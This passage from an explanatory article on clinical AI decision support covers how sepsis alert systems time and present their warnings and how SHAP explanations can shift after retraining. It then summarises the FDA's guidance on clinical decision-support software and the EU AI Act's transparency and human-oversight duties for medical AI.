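Using a display outside the record system takes extra time with every patient. Sepsis Watch ran as a separate application, and nurses still went to the record for notes and test results. This was manageable for nurses whose job was to monitor patients, but an emergency physician would be less likely to switch between two screens.

Warnings can also arrive after physicians have made their decision. Sepsis Watch physicians complained about calls that interrupted them but gave no new information. Nurses sometimes added to the delay by waiting until they had enough information to feel confident about calling. Duke later dropped the calls for patients when physicians had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. The team also made the risk trend lines less prominent, although a similar line was the most popular part of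 AICare.

A model can look accurate because its warnings come late. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An explanation that lists the culture order would accurately describe how the model made its prediction, but it wouldn't help the doctor who had already ordered the culture.

Clinicians want to confirm a problem at the bedside, so an earlier warning isn't always better. After feedback from staff, the TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped clinicians accept the system, though it presumably shortened the lead time.

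*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that retraining a model can shift SHAP credit between strongly correlated variables, but does not measure how often this happens. For example, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. A patient's scores might be +0.6 for creatinine and +0.1 for urea before an update, then +0.1 for creatinine and +0.6 for urea afterwards, with the same predicted risk. A clinician could reasonably think that the patient's condition had changed.

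Before releasing an update, developers could compare the top three contributions from the old and new versions, as they could with retrained copies of RETAIN. Showing one "kidney function" score of +0.7 would hide this change. Any chart of risk or contributions over time should also mark the date of the update.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency last revised on 29 January 2026, gives its interpretation of the four conditions for this exemption:

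1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements from a monitoring device.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision instead of directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

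Software that fails any of the four conditions remains a device under FDA oversight, but failing doesn't make it illegal. Software therefore has to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations only to qualify for the exemption. The four conditions are part of the law, but the guidance is not legally binding.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language. The output should include relevant patient information and identify missing data. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because professionals can't see which key variables influenced the suggestions. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first, much as RetainVis's experts did.

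The guidance allows alternative approaches and does not require SHAP, what-if edits or any other interactive feature. A fixed list of the main factors with clear documentation could be enough. An elaborate interactive display could still fall short if it did not explain how developers trained and validated the model.

Explaining a time-critical recommendation does not stop the software from being a medical device, because the FDA considers that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device however clear its reasons are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "time-critical", though the examples give some idea. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular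 events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours.

The FDA gives over-reliance on automated advice as a reason for the fourth condition. The experiments with wrong predictions suggest that being able to review an explanation often isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the condition, and it would be sensible to include some wrong recommendations in those tests.

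### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, they will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the date is 2 December 2027. In the meantime, medical AI still has to meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

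The transparency duty requires that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe its accuracy and limits. The oversight duty requires that they be able to monitor the system, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together. According to a summary of it by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the two sets of rules together support transparent and explainable design. Neither duty in the Act requires an interactive explanation, but a manufacturer could use one to help clinicians interpret a prediction, alongside written instructions, training and a clear way to override the system. An explanation panel that clinicians never open would contribute little to oversight, so a usage log could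 help the manufacturer decide whether to rely on the panel.
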